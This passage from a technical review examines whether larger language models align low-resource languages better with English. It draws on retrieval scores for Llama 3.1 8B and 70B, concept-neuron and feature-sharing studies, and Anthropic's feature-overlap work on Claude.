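The drop at 1.7 billion parameters is only weak evidence against the threshold idea, even though the model with the steadiest alignment has the weakest correlation between alignment and transfer. Each correlation is based on four points and would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, so these values are nearly uninformative. When Wang and colleagues treated each language pair separately, which gives many more points, the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.72 at all three sizes.

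### BLOOM up to 7.1 billion, and Swahili

Riemenschneider and Frank looked for neurons that respond to meanings rather than grammar in the 560-million-parameter and 7.1-billion-parameter versions. They machine-translated sentences with and without a concept such as "earthquake", then picked the 500 neurons in each language that best distinguished the two groups. Late in the small model's training, any two languages shared about a sixth of these neurons on average. Chance would give about half a percent, since the model has roughly 100,000 neurons.

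In the 560-million-parameter model, alignment rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 100,000 and then hardly changed. So alignment can also rise without collapsing in a model this small, at least for concepts, which removes much of the case for a threshold.

The 7.1-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern, although the bottleneck argument predicts that a model with almost 13 times as many parameters, trained on the same text, would merge its languages later or less. The checkpoints are too sparse to rule out a modest delay, and the comparison can't show which model shares more, because the larger one was tested on half as many concepts and had far more neurons from which to pick 500. Riemenschneider and Frank show that languages merge during training, but not that a lack of room causes it.

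They also forced the concept neurons on and let the 560-million-parameter model write freely. At step 10,000, neurons found with Spanish sentences about earthquakes made it write mostly Spanish. At step 400,000, the same procedure produced mostly English text, which in their example was still about earthquakes. Neurons found with Swahili sentences produced no notable amount of Swahili at any checkpoint.

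One reading is that Swahili sentences activate shared concepts that the model can express only in its stronger languages. That would be fairly good news for an auditor, who needs the model to represent Swahili input in the shared space but not to write Swahili. But the Swahili result covers only the output's language, not whether the concept survived. The published examples in which it did are from Spanish and Chinese, so the Swahili neurons may just have left the model to write in its default languages. Riemenschneider and Frank did not report this experiment for the 7.1-billion-parameter model, so it is unknown whether size changes the outcome.

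### PreAlign and the transfer of facts

The best evidence that size helps comes from what models can do rather than from their hidden states. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *PREALIGN*, trained models of three sizes on 10 billion tokens of English and 100 million each of Chinese, German, Arabic and Russian. They taught the models invented facts in English, then tested them in the other languages by asking them to pick the one true statement out of four, where guessing would score 25 percent.

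| Parameters | Ordinary joint training | With word matching beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 26% | 54% |
| 400 million | 38% | 65% |
| 1.3 billion | 47% | 73% |

Averaged over the four languages, the smallest model was at chance after ordinary joint training, and the larger ones did steadily better. Li and colleagues take this to mean that languages align spontaneously only in larger models. But larger models probably also learn the English facts better, which may explain some of the improvement, and Li and colleagues don't report English scores on this test by model size.

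One method teaches the model to represent words and their translations similarly before the main training. The smallest model trained this way outperformed the largest one trained without it, so explicitly linking the languages helped more than a ninefold increase in parameters.

Partial alignment seems to be enough for some kinds of transfer but not others. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a copy of English in the 150-million model. During ordinary joint training, the hidden representations of matching words grew more similar, and an inference skill learned in English reached 75 percent accuracy in the copy, against 80 percent in English. But the transfer of facts was still at 26.5 percent. A rising alignment score therefore does not guarantee that a particular English-trained detector will work.

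### When the shared space appears in training

If a lack of room forces languages to merge, they should be separate at first. Körner and colleagues found little sign of this in EuroLLM-1.7B. At 26 checkpoints, they inserted concept representations into a translation, either averaged over several languages or taken from English alone. They found that the two worked about equally well from early on, and conclude that language-specific concept spaces do not strongly precede shared ones.

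The conflict with BLOOM may only be due to timing. The 560-million-parameter BLOOM model was trained on 341 billion tokens in somewhat more than 600,000 steps. Its mostly Spanish output at step 10,000 therefore came after roughly 5 billion tokens, and its alignment was close to its final level after a little over 50 billion. EuroLLM's first checkpoint comes at about 48 billion tokens, by which time any separate phase could have ended.

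Körner and colleagues repeated part of the work on two larger models. Apertus, with 8 billion parameters, already had a shared space at its first checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens. OLMo-2, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on an English collection that contained other languages only by accident. Concepts averaged over several languages worked less well in OLMo-2 than in EuroLLM, a model a quarter of its size. This suggests that multilingual text matters more than parameters here, but the three models differ in too many ways to isolate either factor.

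The shared space also has weak spots in well-resourced languages. When the English word for a concept was rare, inserting the concept often produced a wrong translation, and for the rarest French and Spanish words it did worse than ordinary translation. Native speakers who read the outputs found that some apparent gains were changes of word sense. For example, the French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and averaging over languages made the model more likely to choose "lawyer".

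### Which tests include low-resource languages?

Very few of these experiments include a language that is actually short of text.

| Study | Sizes compared | Languages with the least text |
|---|---|---|
| Dufter and Schütze | Hidden states 64 and 768 wide | None (English and an artificial copy) |
| Howe and Wingate, main experiments | 1.1 million to 1 billion | None (artificial copies of English) |
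| Wang and colleagues | 560 million to 1.7 billion | Basque, Marathi, Tamil, Urdu |
| Riemenschneider and Frank | 560 million and 7.1 billion | Swahili, with text generation reported at 560 million only |
| Li and colleagues | 150 million to 1.3 billion | None (Chinese, German, Arabic and Russian, each cut to 1% of the English text) |
| Körner and colleagues | 1.7 billion, plus two unrelated models | Estonian and Finnish at about 1%, Swahili unseen |

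Wang and colleagues come closest to what is needed, but they compare model sizes using averages over language pairs. These averages give Urdu no more weight than Spanish, so a widening gap would be hard to see. Li and colleagues control the amount of text well, but their 100 million tokens are still over a hundred times the size of the Mossi collection. They also drew those tokens from languages with plenty of clean text, which leaves out the mislabelled pages and Bible verses that make up much of the text actually available in low-resource languages.

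Riemenschneider and Frank also trained a 257-million-parameter model on equal amounts of text in 16 languages, including Zulu, Xhosa, Shona and Swahili. The Germanic and Romance languages still aligned more closely with each other than with these four, although all use the Latin alphabet. If that also holds in larger models, a language such as Zulu would be at a disadvantage even with as much text as Dutch, because Zulu has fewer close relatives among the languages that dominate the training data.

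## Which languages gained when Llama 3.1 grew from 8 to 70 billion parameters?

The experiments so far included at most a handful of languages with little text. Kargaran and colleagues published retrieval scores for 203 combinations of language and script in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (July 2024). On average, the larger model aligned languages clearly better with English. But about 50 languages already scored near the maximum in the 8B model, and the 70B model still matched fewer than half of the sentences in about 60 others.

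### Recovering the scores

Each figure that Kargaran and colleagues publish is a best-layer retrieval score times the model's English accuracy on Belebele, the reading test. That accuracy was 0.8767 for the 8B model and 0.9456 for the 70B. The product goes up with size even if a language's alignment stays the same, because the larger model reads English better. Dividing by the English accuracy removes this effect. For Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, the published products are 0.15 and 0.59, so the retrieval scores are

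8B: 0.15 / 0.8767 = 0.17

70B: 0.59 / 0.9456 = 0.62

With 100 test sentences per language, the smaller model matched 17 correctly and the larger matched 62. A recovered score can be off by one sentence because the published products have only two decimals.

The division changes the comparison between the two models most for the strongest languages. The product for French rises from 0.88 to 0.94, but its retrieval score falls from 1.00 to 0.99. The product for Greek is 0.87 in both models, but its retrieval score falls from 0.99 to 0.92.

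### Three groups of languages

About 50 languages, including most of the large European ones, Chinese, Arabic and Vietnamese, already scored 0.95 or more at 8 billion parameters, which is effectively the ceiling. Roughly 90 others scored below 0.95 in the small model and at least 0.5 in the large one. About 25 of these had scored below 0.5 in the small model, and the biggest gains are among them. The remaining 60 or so languages scored below 0.5 in both models.

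| Group | Language | 8B | 70B | Gap to French, 8B | Gap to French, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the ceiling | French | 1.00 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Large gains | Uyghur | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| | Odia | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| | Khmer | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Still far behind | Yoruba | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| | Amharic | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| | Tigrinya | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
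| | Nuer | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The larger model closed more than half of the gap for Odia, Khmer, Samoan and Uyghur, a Turkic language of western China. Samoan's score rose from 0.23 to 0.70. Tigrinya and Nuer, a language of South Sudan and Ethiopia, gained little or nothing. Yoruba's score doubled and Amharic's rose fivefold, but each closed only about a fifth of its gap to French. Searching with an English sentence would still fail to find its Amharic translation most of the time.

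The gains in the middle group are far too large to be sampling error. The small changes at the bottom are harder to interpret because each model is scored on its best layer, and the 70B model has more layers to choose from. A layer that matched sentences at random would get two or more right about 9 percent of the time. If 32 layers guessed independently, the best of them would almost certainly reach two, which is Tigrinya's score in the 8B model. Even 80 layers guessing independently would reach Tigrinya's 70B score of five only about once in 80 tries, so the 70B model probably does connect some Tigrinya to English. Standard Moroccan Tamazight, written in Tifinagh, went from 0.01 to 0.02, which is no better than guessing in either model.

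All 60 or so languages in the last group scored at least slightly higher in the larger model. This is evidence against the bottleneck argument and fits the abstraction argument better, including its requirement for a minimum amount of text. The top group shows no gain, but this test couldn't have shown much of one. Scores for Greek, Thai (0.95 to 0.92) and Galician (1.00 to 0.96) fell by a few sentences each, which may be noise.

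### Why one average rose and the other barely moved

Kargaran and colleagues also report averages for the 116 non-English languages in both FLORES and Belebele, just over half of the full list. They repeated the measurement on Bible verses for 101 languages.

| Average over languages | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES, best layer | 0.654 | 0.773 |
| FLORES, mean of all layers | 0.396 | 0.411 |
| Bible, best layer | 0.421 | 0.660 |
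| Bible, mean of all layers | 0.210 | 0.317 |
| Belebele accuracy, languages other than English | 0.571 | 0.768 |
| Belebele accuracy, English | 0.877 | 0.946 |

On FLORES, the best-layer score rose by 0.119, but the layer average rose by only 0.015. The difference in depth between the models could explain why the average rose less. The layer average was 61 percent of the best-layer score in the 8B model and 53 percent in the 70B model. If each language had its best score throughout one block of layers and zero elsewhere, that block would span about 19 of the 8B model's 32 layers and about 43 of the 70B model's 80.

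This picture is rough because real scores rise and fall gradually, and it doesn't explain why the share would shrink. A larger model might use a greater fraction of its layers to turn text into concepts and concepts back into text. Or the weaker languages might match English only in a narrow band of layers, adding a lot to the best-layer score but little to the average. The results on Bible verses don't support either explanation as a general rule, because the share there was 50 percent in the smaller model and 48 percent in the larger.

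Reading accuracy is a reason to prefer the best-layer score here. Average accuracy in languages other than English rose by 20 points, and the gap to English fell from 31 points to 18, which the flat layer average would not predict. Kargaran and colleagues found that, across languages, the layer average's correlation with Belebele accuracy was 0.95 in the 8B model and 0.83 in the 70B, while the best layer's was 0.94 and 0.92. They note that averaging over layers leaves many low-resource languages with scores near zero, even though the models can answer some of the questions in those languages. On harder exam questions, machine-translated from English into about 30 languages, the layer average predicted accuracy better at both sizes, but those sets contain fewer low-resource languages.

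The larger gains on the Bible may partly reflect memorisation. Kargaran and colleagues searched the training collection of OLMo, another open model, and found 92 times as many documents with exact sentences from their Bible set as with sentences from FLORES. When they represented each verse by its last token alone, the correlation between best-layer score and reading accuracy was 0.80 in the 8B model but 0.53 in the 70B. With the usual weighted average over tokens, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.89. The larger model seems to have memorised more of the verses, so the FLORES figures are more reliable for judging the effect of size.

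### Did both models see the same text?

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes a single corpus of about 15 trillion tokens for the whole family, but gives a specific count, 15.6 trillion, only for the 405B model. The 8B and 70B models therefore very probably trained on the same mixture of languages, though it is less certain that they trained on the same number of tokens.

*A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces Meta's list of settings for the three sizes. The 8B and 70B models have the same vocabulary size, 128,000 tokens, which removes one common source of difference. Their peak learning rates differ by a factor of two, as is normal for models of different sizes. The survey puts multilingual text at 8 percent of the corpus. That would be about 1.2 trillion tokens for all languages other than English combined, several times the number BLOOM was trained on. A language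 that made up one ten-thousandth of this text would still have had 120 million tokens.

None of the languages with large gains was among the eight for which Meta optimised Llama 3. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) lists these as English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) notes that Meta trained the models on more languages than these, and Uyghur and Odia were presumably in the web text used for training. Kargaran and colleagues tested the versions without instruction training, so tuning for the eight languages should not have affected the results.

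As with BLOOM, there is only one training run of each size. There are also only two sizes, which is too few to show whether Amharic would keep rising or level off. Kargaran and colleagues did not include the 405B model, which would have provided a third size.

### Script

Some languages appear in FLORES in two scripts. Comparing the two versions is the cleanest way to test the effect of script with these data, because the sentences and the model stay the same.

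| Language | Script | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | Arabic | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| | Latin | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Minangkabau (Indonesia) | Latin | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| | Arabic | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Script makes a large difference in both models, but neither script is better in itself. Arabic does well in Arabic script, while Minangkabau, Acehnese and Banjar, all from Indonesia, do well in Latin script. The difference probably depends on how much text in each language and script the model was trained on. Nearly nine times the parameters raised the share of romanised Arabic sentences that were aligned to only about half, even though Arabic in its usual spelling was already almost perfectly aligned.

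Kargaran and colleagues remark that among languages with very little text, those in Latin script tend to score higher, probably because the tokeniser suits Latin letters better. At 8 billion parameters, for example, Mossi scored 0.18, while Amharic, which has far more text, scored 0.05. The advantage may be shallow, because names and numbers look alike in Mossi and English, and a model could match some sentences on those alone. At 70 billion parameters, Mossi reached only 0.26, while Khmer, which had one fewer sentence matched than Mossi at 8 billion, reached 0.62.

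An unusual script may therefore slow a language down, but it is not a permanent barrier. Khmer and Odia each have their own script and made some of the largest gains. This complicates an explanation in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (Meyer and Buys, 2026), which found that Amharic's hidden states behaved unlike those of other languages with as much text. The paper attributes this to Amharic's script, Ge'ez, because Amharic shares no tokens with the other 29 languages in the study. But all 29 use the Latin alphabet, so the study had no other non-Latin language for comparison.

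### Web text and related languages

Meyer and Buys also group their languages by how much text each has in MADLAD-400, a multilingual collection drawn from Common Crawl. This is only a stand-in for the amounts in Llama's training data, which Meta has not published by language. Combining their groups with the recovered retrieval scores gives the following for some of the African languages.

| Web text in MADLAD-400 | Language | 8B | 70B |
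|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million to 5 billion characters | Hausa | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| | Kinyarwanda | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| | Amharic | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 100 to 500 million | Igbo | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| | Zulu | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| | Yoruba | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Under 100 million | Twi | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| | Lingala | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| | Ewe | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Scores rise with the amount of text, but only loosely. Swahili, also in the top of the three groups, scored above 0.8 in both models. But Twi, from Ghana, outscored Yoruba at both sizes despite having less text, and Amharic scored lower than languages with a fraction of its text. Scores vary at least as much within each group as between groups, so the amount of text alone is a poor predictor of which languages will gain from a larger model. Text quality could explain part of the spread, since a collection made mostly of Bible verses or mislabelled pages can have as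 many characters as a good one.

Related languages help explain some cases. Turkish and Kazakh, which are related to Uyghur, already scored about 0.94 and 0.70 in the smaller model, and Uyghur may have joined them once the model was large enough to connect them despite Uyghur's Arabic script. Tigrinya's closest well-known relative is Amharic, which was itself at the floor. Huang and colleagues, who used neuron states instead of hidden states, report a few scores between pairs of low-resource languages in Llama 3.1 8B. The highest, 0.53, was for Kazakh and Tatar, two Turkic languages written in Cyrillic. Gujarati and Banjar, which are unrelated, scored 0.22.

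Lao scored only 0.08 in the 8B model and 0.23 in the 70B, although Thai, its close relative, already scored 0.95 in the 8B. The two languages are so close that speakers of one can often follow the other. Khmer has no close relative with plenty of text, yet it did far better than Lao. The Lao and Thai scripts look similar but use different characters, so a tokeniser treats them as unrelated. If a language benefits from a relative through shared tokens or through pages that mix the two languages, Lao may lack both.

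These factors vary together here. Khmer may have more text than Lao in Meta's corpus, and the languages with the most text often also have a standard spelling and well-kept websites. A proper test would add text for one language and change nothing else, which isn't possible with the Llama models.

### Newer model families

These models date from 2024, and no published study appears to have measured two-way retrieval at several sizes of a newer family such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 or Apertus. Kargaran and colleagues run a public leaderboard, but about a year after posting its data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, they had not uploaded any more. Huang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 14B, both from 2024 as well.

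The closest recent work, *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026), compared 27 ways of scoring alignment, including retrieval, on 44 languages and 997 FLORES sentences. It tested only one size from each model family (Qwen3 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B), so it can't show the effect of scale. Its results do suggest that alignment scores remain useful on newer models. Each model's best-performing score had a correlation of between 0.70 and 0.97 with reading accuracy, though picking the best of 27 inflates these figures. Amharic was again the weakest language for Ministral 3, in both topic classification and reading.

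Meyer and Buys compared three sizes each of Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 to 12 billion) and Qwen3 (1.7 to 8 billion), but on a different measure. For each language they averaged the cosine between the hidden states of random pairs of tokens, which shows how crowded that language's states are. Low-resource languages were generally more crowded. Halfway through the Llama models, the rank correlation between a language's amount of text and its crowding was −0.89, −0.89 and −0.93, from smallest model to largest. In Qwen3 it was −0.85, −0.91 and −0.89. In both families, the correlation was thus as strong in the larger models as in the smaller ones. Gemma 3 was less regular, with a positive correlation at 1 billion parameters (0.47) and negative ones at 4 and 12 billion (−0.75 and −0.71). A rank correlation doesn't measure how far apart the languages are, so the gap could narrow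 while the correlation stayed the same. All nine models also have far fewer than 70 billion parameters, the size at which the Llama 3.1 comparison found gains.

*Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) reports how accurately the versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters answered school maths problems in several languages. As the models grew, average accuracy in the target languages rose from 73 to 88 and then 93 percent, and what the paper calls the cross-lingual transfer gap fell from 13.4 points to 7.9 and then 4.1. Llama's reading scores moved in the same direction, but Gemma's accuracy is near the top, so part of the narrowing is again a ceiling effect. The gap is also an average, so it can't show which languages closed it. Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest model of the next generation in these results, had a gap of only 5.0 points because it did badly overall, solving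 just 13 percent of the problems in the target languages.

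## Do larger models reuse more of the same features across languages?

Features can show what matching hidden states have in common, while the Llama 3.1 scores only measure how many sentences each model matched with their translations. If a feature for drought is active on an English news report and on its Yoruba translation, the model represents at least that concept the same way in both. The best-known evidence that such sharing grows with model size comes from Anthropic and covers English, French and Chinese. Among open models, larger Qwen3 models share slightly more than smaller ones, about the same, or slightly less, depending on the measure. Only one of these size comparisons includes a language with as little available text as Amharic.

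### Anthropic's experiment

Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They ran all three versions through Claude 3.5 Haiku and listed the features active anywhere in the paragraph at each layer. For each pair of languages, they computed the feature overlap between the two versions and, as a baseline, between unrelated paragraphs. They then compared Haiku with a smaller model.

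Feature overlap between languages was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle, which fits the three stages seen in the "small" example. Haiku had more overlap than the smaller model, and the increase was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the two pairs without a common alphabet. Anthropic reports in its summary that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does.

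The gain for pairs with Chinese suggests that Haiku connects languages by meaning more than the smaller model does. English and French share many spellings, names and word fragments, so even a small model can link them through their tokens. Chinese shares few of these with English, so a link between the two has to depend mostly on meaning. Amharic also shares no alphabet with English, but it has far less training text than Chinese, so the gain may not extend to it.

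### English as the default output

The same work found signs that English keeps a special position in Haiku. In the prompts about the opposite of "small", the shared features for largeness raised the probability of the English words "large" and "big" more directly than that of their French or Chinese equivalents. Output in the other languages depended more on additional, language-specific features for largeness.

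The features for an English quotation mark had little direct effect on the English word "large". Instead, they suppressed features that would have held back that word and favoured its equivalents in other languages. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is truly multilingual but defaults to English output.

Two languages can therefore share most middle-layer features even if the model needs extra features to write one of them. The model may not learn good versions of those extra features for a language with little training text. This could be why BLOOM did not generate a notable amount of Swahili when Riemenschneider and Frank activated its Swahili concept neurons.

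### What a comparison of two Claude models cannot show

Two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two may differ in more than size. Lindsey and colleagues do not name the smaller model, and Anthropic does not publish parameter counts for Haiku. If the smaller model was trained on less text or a different mix of languages, that would explain some of the difference in feature sharing. If its dictionary has fewer than Haiku's 30 million features, that would be another difference between the two.

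The ratio is also hard to interpret without the underlying values. Increases from 5 to 11 percent and from 30 to 65 percent are both more than a doubling, but they would describe very different models. Anthropic's summary doesn't specify whether the ratio was calculated before or after subtracting the overlap between unrelated paragraphs.

Claude's translations are another possible source of bias. Machine translations tend to follow the structure of the original closely, which would make a text and its translation look more alike than two texts that people wrote independently. Text written by Claude may also be unusually easy for other Claude models to represent. Both effects probably raised overlap in both models, but not necessarily by the same amount.

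Anthropic describes the result as evidence for "a kind of conceptual universality". The experiment supports this for three languages with plenty of text, but provides no evidence about Yoruba or Amharic. The difference between these groups of languages matters because French was at the ceiling in the Llama 3.1 scores and Amharic was near the floor.

### Sharing in small open models

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) measured feature sharing in five open models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Each model attempted up to 250 school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They kept only the problems that a model had solved correctly in all six languages, and trained a sparse autoencoder at each selected layer on the hidden states from those solutions. Each autoencoder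 allowed at most 128 active features per token, and they measured sharing between two languages as the number of features active in both, divided by 128.

This measure gives higher values than feature overlap. If two texts each have 128 active features and share 62 percent of them, Anthropic's overlap formula gives 0.62/(2 − 0.62), or 0.45.

Two of the models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, belong to the same family. They have 28 and 36 layers, so the table compares them at similar relative depths.

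| Position in the network | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| About 60% of the way through | 11.5% | 15.5% |
| About 74% | 17.8% | 24.2% |
| About 85% | 30.3% | 37.0% |
| About 96% | 62.4% | 51.4% |

The larger model shared more until about nine-tenths of the way through, and the smaller model shared more after that. Bogdanov and Huang describe the two as tracking each other closely, which seems fair. The comparison is slightly uneven, though. The smaller model solved 151 problems in all six languages and the larger one solved 202, so the larger model's figures include problems that the smaller one could not solve in every language. The larger model's dictionary also had 10,240 features, compared with 8,192 for the smaller model.

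Feature sharing differed much more between model families than between sizes. Llama-3.2-3B shared 4 to 6 percent of its features, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini 1 to 17 percent, and Gemma-3-4B 87 to 96 percent. Bogdanov and Huang suggest that architecture matters more than scale. However, these families also differ in training data and tokenisers, and the comparison includes only one model from each of the three.

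These percentages probably don't measure shared meaning. The most consistently shared features responded to things like sentence-ending punctuation or the verb that introduces the answer. The percentages also have no baseline from unrelated problems, which matters most for Gemma. Bogdanov and Huang note that Gemma shares about 90 percent of its features whichever problems they compare. A model could therefore have a high percentage even if those features represent little of the problem's content.

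The Llama figure is just as hard to trust. The larger Llama 3.1 8B had perfect or near-perfect retrieval scores for most large European languages, which would be surprising if models in this family represented languages almost entirely separately. Only 60 problems qualified for Llama-3.2-3B, and each of its autoencoders trained on an average of about 46,000 hidden states, compared with about 390,000 for Qwen3-4B. This limited training data may partly explain the low share.

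The measured fraction of shared features can depend heavily on the autoencoder's dictionary. Bogdanov and Huang trained a second set of autoencoders with an added reward for giving similar features to solutions of the same problem, regardless of language. At one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, the shared fraction rose from 18 to 45 percent, although the model and its hidden states were the same. In Llama-3.2-3B, the highest share at any layer rose from 6 to 17 percent. The difference in this fraction between two models can therefore be smaller than the difference between two dictionaries for one model.

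### Active in both languages, but doing the same job?

A feature can be active in two languages without having the same function in both. Bogdanov and Huang tested this by replacing the values of features active in both languages with their values from the other language, then checking whether the model's most probable next token changed. If the features were fully interchangeable, the token would rarely change.

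In Qwen3-1.7B, the swap changed the next token in 36 percent of cases at the layer with the most sharing, and in 21 percent at a layer where the model shared only 24 percent of its features. The difference is partly because the swap changed more features at once at the layer with the most sharing. Per feature, the disruption was lower there. In most controls, values from a different problem disrupted the output more than values from the same problem in another language, so the shared features carry some of the problem's content. The exceptions include Gemma, where the two kinds of swap were about equally disruptive at the layer tested.

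*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) found a starker mismatch between features' activity and their effects in Gemma 2 2B. It identified 22 features that were consistently active during translation across four combinations of source, target and prompt language. Only one had the expected effect across the wider set of language pairs, improving translations when strengthened and harming them when removed. The other 21 had small or inconsistent effects. Counting the features active in several languages can therefore overstate how much of the model's processing those languages share.

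### English and Mandarin in Qwen3, up to 32 billion parameters

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, compared Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters without a sparse autoencoder. They recorded hidden states for 100,000 tokens of English and Mandarin text, compressed them, and grouped tokens whose compressed states were close together, treating each cluster as a concept. A cluster can be curved or irregular, unlike a sparse autoencoder's feature, which is a single direction.

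For each of 5,000 English sentences and their Mandarin translations, the researchers calculated how the sentence's tokens were spread over the clusters. If an English sentence has half its weight on cluster A and half on cluster B, and its translation has 0.2 on A and 0.8 on C, the two share 0.2 of their weight. The researchers then shuffled the Mandarin sentences 200 times per layer and subtracted the average shared weight of the mismatched pairs from that of the true translations. Every column of the table except the last shows averages over layers.

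| Model | Translations | Shuffled pairs | Difference | Largest difference at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 | 0.119 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 | 0.082 |

GPT-2, which OpenAI trained almost entirely on English, shared no more features across languages than expected by chance. Among the Qwen3 models, the uncorrected score was highest in the 32B model, but the score for shuffled pairs rose even more, so the difference between the two shrank as the models grew.

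The decline is small and depends partly on the baseline correction. With the correction used for CKA, which divides the difference from the baseline by the largest possible difference, the three Qwen3 models score about 0.061, 0.054 and 0.052. These scores are nearly flat from 8 to 32 billion parameters. The peak values fell more clearly, even though the 32B model has the most layers from which to take a peak.

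The method may also suit large models less well. Specht and colleagues used 100,000 tokens and the same clustering settings for every model, but a larger model may draw finer distinctions that need more tokens. In a typical layer, fewer than half of the tokens belonged to any cluster. The decline is therefore weak evidence that large models share less across languages, but the table is evidence against a steady, general increase.

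Specht and colleagues compared concept clusters between models and found that layers at similar depths matched closely across the 4B, 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3, but much less closely between Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Like the results for the small models, this suggests that model family matters more than size.

The results also differ on where sharing is greatest. Anthropic finds the most sharing in the middle layers, Bogdanov and Huang find it near the end, and Specht and colleagues' Qwen3 results peak in the first quarter of the network. The methods differ enough to account for much of this. Anthropic counted features anywhere in a paragraph, while Bogdanov and Huang looked at the tokens leading up to an answer, where solutions in all languages follow a similar format.

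### Amharic, Tatar and Serbian

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) has the only feature comparison here that covers two sizes of one model family and includes clearly low-resource languages. It used Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, with autoencoders of about 32,000 and 64,000 features, and 5,000 comments, half of them toxic, in each of 13 languages, including Amharic and Tatar.

For each language and layer, the researchers ranked features by how much more often they were active on toxic comments than on clean ones, and kept the top ten. They then computed the overlap between the top-ten lists for each pair of languages. If two languages share five of their ten features, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and between European languages, and much lower between more distant languages. It was somewhat higher and more stable in the 8B model. Larger dictionaries tend to split features,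 which would make the lists less likely to match, so dictionary size probably doesn't explain the increase.

A stricter test used the features found in English to classify comments in the other languages, counting a comment as toxic if any of these features was active on any of its tokens. In English, this rule scored above 0.90 on F1, which combines the share of toxic comments caught with the share of flagged comments that are toxic. The English features also worked well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic and Chinese, and especially poorly in Amharic. Performance across languages was better and more stable in the 8B model.

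This is the closest thing to direct evidence that size helps features carry over to low-resource languages, but it does not show that Amharic itself benefited. The improvement is reported for the languages in general, so a gain in European languages alone could produce it. F1 also has a high baseline here, because half of the test comments are toxic and flagging every comment would score 0.67. A rule that flags a comment when any token triggers it would tend towards that score in a language such as Amharic if the tokeniser splits words into many fragments, since each fragment is another chance of a false alarm.

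Tests with Serbian show more precisely what happens in a language with less text. Serbian makes up about 0.2 to 0.27 percent of Common Crawl pages, roughly 50 times Amharic's share, so it is only moderately short of text. People write it in both Latin and Cyrillic script, and a program can convert one into the other without loss. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used this to compare sentences that differ only in script.

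Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and compared the features active on the last token of each sentence in Gemma-3-27B. The overlap, averaged over all layers, was:

| Comparison | Feature overlap |
|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin script | 0.73 |
| An English sentence and its English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
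| Unrelated English and Russian sentences | 0.13 |

Two texts that share only their meaning have three times the overlap of unrelated ones. Script had the smallest effect, whereas the Llama 3.1 scores showed a large gap between Arabic and Latin script. Serbian speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin script, so the model has probably seen a good amount of each, while romanised Standard Arabic is rare.

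Karne then selected features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and had a label describing their content, such as "political leaders". These should also be active on the Serbian version. At a late layer, they were missing in 30 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent for an English paraphrase. They were missing in 35 percent of cases for Serbian text in Cyrillic and 26 percent in Latin script, which Karne relates to the smaller amount of Serbian Cyrillic on the web. At layer 16 of 62, Serbian was close to the others, with 21 percent missing compared with 15 percent for the English paraphrase.

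Karne selected features by their activity in English and Russian, so the figures exaggerate the disadvantage of any third language. A missing feature also doesn't always mean lost content, since a more general feature may have been active instead.

Karne repeated the analysis on Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B. The four comparisons and the miss rates each kept the same order at every size, with Serbian Cyrillic having the worst miss rate. The disadvantage of Cyrillic also grew with depth in all three models. The size of each effect may have changed, but a 27-fold increase in parameters did not remove the disadvantage of the languages and scripts with less text.

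### The language mix in training

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* held model size constant and varied the training text. It used four models of about 178 million parameters. English made up between 20 and 90 percent of their training text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese shared the rest equally. The researchers scored each transcoder feature from 0, for a feature active in only one language, to 1, for a feature equally active in all five.

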